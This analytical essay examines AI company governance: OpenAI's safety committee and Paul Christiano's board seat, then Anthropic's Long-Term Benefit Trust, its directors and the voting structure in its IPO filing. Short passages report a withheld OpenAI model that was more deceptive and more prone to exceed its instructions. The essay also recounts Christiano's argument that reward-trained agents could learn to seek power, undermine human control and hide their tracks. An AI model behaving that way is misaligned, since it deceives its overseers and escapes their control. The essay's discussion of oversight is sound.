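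On September 28, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model had done badly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. On November 17, the company published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report for a later version.

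This was a costly decision in the right direction, but it is weak evidence that the SSC is effective, because Jackson treats it as the company's own choice and doesn't mention the committee. It is good when an internal process catches a bad model, but that also leaves less for directors to do. Jackson mainly objects that no private company should be making this decision, because its competitors gain whenever it holds back. A stronger SSC would only partly address this objection, since it has no power over competitors.

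### Paul Christiano's seat

In September 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going to work on AI safety for the US government.

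Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is therefore the second Foundation director who isn't also a director of the company, and OpenAI had promised to have a second by late October. He owes no duty to the company's stockholders. He has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and, if the SSC's other members are the same as in 2025, one of five on the SSC. The memorandum guarantees full access to the company's board meetings and information to the SSC's chair, but not to other observers.

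The appointment also deprived the government of much of the help of an unusually qualified evaluator. Christiano kept his job as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests advanced models. But the Foundation said that he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which had been a large part of his work. The benefit of his seat at OpenAI has to be large enough to make up for that loss.

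In a blog post, Christiano wrote that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, perhaps within months and perhaps not for several years (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He wrote that within six months of full automation, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it has in nearly a decade, and he believes the result would be superintelligence.

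The second part of his argument is that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, which could teach an agent to seek power, undermine human control and cover its tracks if doing so gets more reward. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical worry. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, in which case most people could die.

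He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He gave the numbers to show how big he thinks the problem is, and didn't claim to have a model that produces precise estimates. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. But he thinks a leading company can do a lot on its own by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He joined because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk".

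Much of the danger Christiano describes would come from models that the company uses for its own research and may never have released. If he is right, the SSC's most useful work would be overseeing what OpenAI trains and how it uses its models internally. Wiblin guessed that the committee could probably block training as well as releases. The memorandum supports his guess by giving the committee oversight of "model development", but the only power it spells out is the power to halt a release.

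### Joining or staying away

A month later, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the opposite recommendation in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio was addressing employees, and some reasons for an employee to leave don't apply to a director. Most employees at AI companies help build more capable models, even if they work on safety, because safety work also makes the models easier to sell. Christiano's job on the board involves no such work. Managers can also overrule employees, while an SSC member has a vote on whether to overrule the chief executive.

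The worry about endorsement applies more strongly to a director than to safety staff. Few people outside OpenAI know who works on its safety team, but the Foundation publicly announced Christiano's appointment and praised him as "an independent voice". The announcement came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when the company badly needed people to trust its oversight. If Christiano's presence persuades regulators or the public to worry less, and the company carries on as before, he will have made things worse. Critics raised the same objection to Open Philanthropy's seat in 2017.

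Christiano anticipated this and wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A disclaimer on a personal blog will reach far fewer people than the news of his appointment. But if OpenAI had only wanted reassurance, it could have chosen a director with less alarming views. When he joined, Christiano also told the public that there was a 15% risk of catastrophe within three years and that OpenAI was not on track to deal with it.

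He can also resign, which would embarrass OpenAI for the same reason that his name is valuable. The leverage this gives him depends on what his duty of confidentiality would let him say afterward. Toner waited six months after leaving the board to describe Altman's conduct in any detail. An unexplained resignation would still be a warning, but people could easily attribute it to something else.

The weak point in Christiano's reply is that outsiders can verify little of what the SSC does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee delayed releases, what it knew before the break-in and what staff it has. Christiano could press for the same disclosures from inside, and OpenAI could publish most of the answers without revealing anything dangerous. He told people not to take his word that joining was worthwhile, but the public will have to if the committee remains this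 secretive.

Bengio's advice and Christiano's choice also affect each other. The SSC relies on OpenAI's safety and security teams for information. If the employees who care most about safety leave, Christiano and Kolter will have fewer people to warn them when a briefing omits something. But employees have more reason to stay if someone on the committee will listen to them and can act on what they say.

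## Anthropic's trust, from its founding in 2023 to the stock market in 2026

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't halt a release themselves, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They elect directors, who could vote to halt one, but until April 2026 the Trust's directors were a minority of the board.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned something like the Trust almost from the start. Its first agreements with investors, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company searched for trustees and had lawyers look for flaws in the design. It published the design in September 2023.

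Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but it thought this was not enough, because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue its directors. It therefore made the Trust a stockholder. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which have no economic value but let it elect and remove some of the directors. The number would grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and would reach a majority of the board within four years. Investors in the latest funding round and any later ones got one seat.

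The Trust has five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who isn't doing the job, but they also make it easy to replace one who has fallen out with the others.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

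Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, though it expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained board seats. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try.

### Is the Trust powerless?

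Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, criticized this provision in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority or the agreement that governs the Trust, so Stein-Perlman argued that it hadn't shown that the Trust "would be able to actually do anything that stockholders don't like". Meanwhile, Anthropic was citing the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety ahead of profit.

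In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, from the State of Delaware. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that changing the provisions on the Trust required both a set threshold of stockholder votes and the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, 75% means six votes, so once the Trust has elected four directors, at least three of them would have to agree to a change. Stein-Perlman considered finding nothing worse "a small positive update" but thought that all his concerns still stood in some form.

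Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is only one of the documents that matter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, examines the version filed in September 2026. That version has no provision for other stockholders to overrule the Trust, and they can convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only if the Trust consents. The supermajority rule that Anthropic described in 2023 is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The certificate also implies that the Trust has signed a separate voting agreement, also secret, which could conceivably bind it to appoint directors in certain ways.

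Stein-Perlman was right that outsiders couldn't know how hard it would be to take the Trust's power away, and Anthropic didn't tell them for three years. But "powerless" was too strong, since the Trust has appointed directors and nobody has publicly tried to stop it.

There is a decent argument for letting stockholders undo the Trust in some circumstances. Five trustees whom nobody can remove could make terrible decisions, and investors might have refused to fund a company that answered to them. In an earlier case, Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove, however much damage the board did. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that this was "an ill-considered arrangement". However, the decisions stockholders would most want to reverse include the expensive safety decisions that the Trust exists to protect.

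### Filling the board seats

The Trust was slow to use its main power, appointing directors. Its first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board on February 13, 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on April 14. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed him and that Trust appointees now made up a majority of the board.

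This was within the promised four years, but the Trust may have been entitled to a majority much sooner. The certificate tied a step in the Trust's growth to Anthropic raising $6 billion. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found reports that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. However, the two figures may not count the same money, and the certificate let Anthropic's board decide when the company had reached the milestone.

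It was unclear which directors made up the Trust's majority. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment hadn't mentioned the Trust, unlike those for Kreps and Hastings. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, first assumed that the Trust had appointed Liddell. After an exchange with Stein-Perlman, he decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president. If so, the Trust's majority would have depended on one of the executives it was supposed to oversee. Loops reached the more reassuring conclusion that the Trust had appointed Liddell. The September certificate gives common stockholders two seats, which fit Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders one, which fits the investor Yasmin Razavi. That leaves Liddell for the Trust. This is probably right, but the public should not have to infer whom the Trust appointed.

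The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on October 7.

None of the four had made a career in AI safety. Narasimhan has the most relevant experience, since he oversaw the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. An AI safety researcher chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee.

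### From AI safety to public life

The first trustees came mostly from AI safety and charities that effective altruists support. They included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, which studies AI risk among many other things. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, and Kanika Bahl led global health and development organizations. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism charity.

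By October 2026 only Shah was left. One seat was vacant, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, notes that Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology.

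Stein-Perlman had worried that the Trust was losing its AI safety experts without replacing them. Kingston agreed that the Trust now seemed better equipped for foreign policy and economic disruption than for the risk of losing control of AI. He noted that Bernanke was a partial exception, having endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

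Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and does not need Anthropic's approval. In a confrontation, that experience and independence may matter more than knowing how to train a model. But the trustees also advise the company on AI risk, and they have to find directors who can tell when a safety report leaves something out. At least one of the five trustees should be able to recognize such omissions themselves.

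Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure raises a different problem, because he went from overseeing Anthropic's leaders to working for them within months. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in 2026. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. Cuéllar left that August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

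Nobody has suggested that Cuéllar did anything improper, and his experience suits the new job. But trustees are supposed to be independent because they have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the prospect of a senior job there is one. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who would offer it. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a year or two after they leave would largely fix this.

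### Who votes on what after the listing

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the start of its roadshow, the sales pitch to investors, to November 10. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
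| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders' single Class F share lets them choose the other three and decide almost everything else that goes to a stockholder vote. It carries 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's ordinary holding at about 240 million shares. By his figures, the seven co-founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away nearly all of that and keep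 their voting majority.

The founders' share also changes who could use the supermajority rule against the Trust. In 2023 the obvious worry was that outside investors would unite against the trustees. If the rule now counts votes in the general way, outsiders can't reach any supermajority without the founders, but the founders could reach one with only some of the outsiders' votes. At a 75% threshold, for example, they would need about half of them.

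Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employees' special stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules give employees a formal version of the power OpenAI's staff used in their 2023 revolt. Using it would be less disruptive than a mass resignation, and Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most stockholders do. But they also own stock, and in a dispute they would probably trust the founders they work for over trustees they have rarely met.

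The Trust's share has no expiration date, but Anthropic has planned for its disappearance. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose if someone uncommitted to that purpose acquired the Class T stock. The Trust was created to make the board more independent, but its power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

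### Could the Trust's directors stop a release?

Suppose the directors whom the Trust elected think a new model is too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei wants to release it anyway.

With all seven seats filled, the Trust's four directors win 4 to 3 only if they all vote together. If Amodei convinces one of them, the release goes ahead by the same margin. This could easily happen, because directors don't take orders from whoever elected them, and these are business executives who would hear about the model mostly from Anthropic's own staff.

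With one of the Trust's seats vacant, the vote would be tied 3 to 3. Under the certificate that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei's side would win. The seat was vacant from Kreps's departure in May until at least October 7. During that time, the Trust's directors could not have stopped a release without persuading Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

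Loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the listing, so the tie-break may not last. Removing it might not help the Trust's directors much, because a motion to stop a release fails on a tie. They would still lose unless the company needed the board's approval to go ahead. The listing also makes it harder to find a fourth vote outside the Trust's directors. Razavi held a seat that investors filled, but the founders will control all three remaining seats.

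In the October filing, the company promises the Trust a majority of the board's "authorized members", meaning seats, whether filled or vacant. Filling Kreps's seat was the easiest way for the trustees to strengthen their position, but they left it empty for more than four months while the company prepared to go public.

The trustees themselves can do little about a particular release. According to the filing, the Trust can elect and remove its directors but has no vote on the other matters that generally go to stockholders. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in German, describes a broader power to block important decisions. The trustees could replace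 a director who sided with Amodei, but they would have to learn of the dispute, agree among themselves and find someone willing to serve before the release date. Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, but an ordinary release is not one of the examples loops gives, which are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

The Trust's directors could also take the more drastic step of firing Amodei. They would need the same four votes, and would then face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. Amodei would still have the support of his allies among the co-founders, who control half of the stockholder vote, and probably of most of the staff.

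### A shield from investors or a check on the founders

The case for the Trust is strongest when the pressure comes from investors. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, and stockholders who have paid that much will dislike seeing Anthropic hold back a finished model. At most listed companies, they could vote out the directors responsible. At Anthropic, they can't remove the Trust's directors, and they can't outvote the founders on the rest. A director can therefore delay a release without worrying that a hedge fund will campaign for the seat.

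But the founders' 50.1% already provides much of this protection. While the founders remain, the Trust's most distinctive contribution would be to overrule them when they are wrong, and there is no publicly known case of it opposing Anthropic's management. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has testified to delaying two models.

The trustees may have changed decisions privately, or they may not have needed to because they and the founders want much the same things. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees for their understanding of AI's risks, and the trustees have chosen new members since then. Agreement between the trustees and founders could mean that Anthropic is behaving well or that the trustees defer to it.

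The filing suggests where they might eventually disagree. Mowshowitz reads it as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A director who thought it should slow down alone would be opposing the strategy it has just presented to the public. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a senior editor at Lawfare, and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita ask what would make a commitment to safety precautions last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

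The Trust should matter more once the founders leave. Their special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in the company that holds it. After that, nobody will have a guaranteed majority of the general vote, and the trustees will still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic then. But that could be decades away, and Christiano and others expect the most dangerous decisions about AI to come within a few years.
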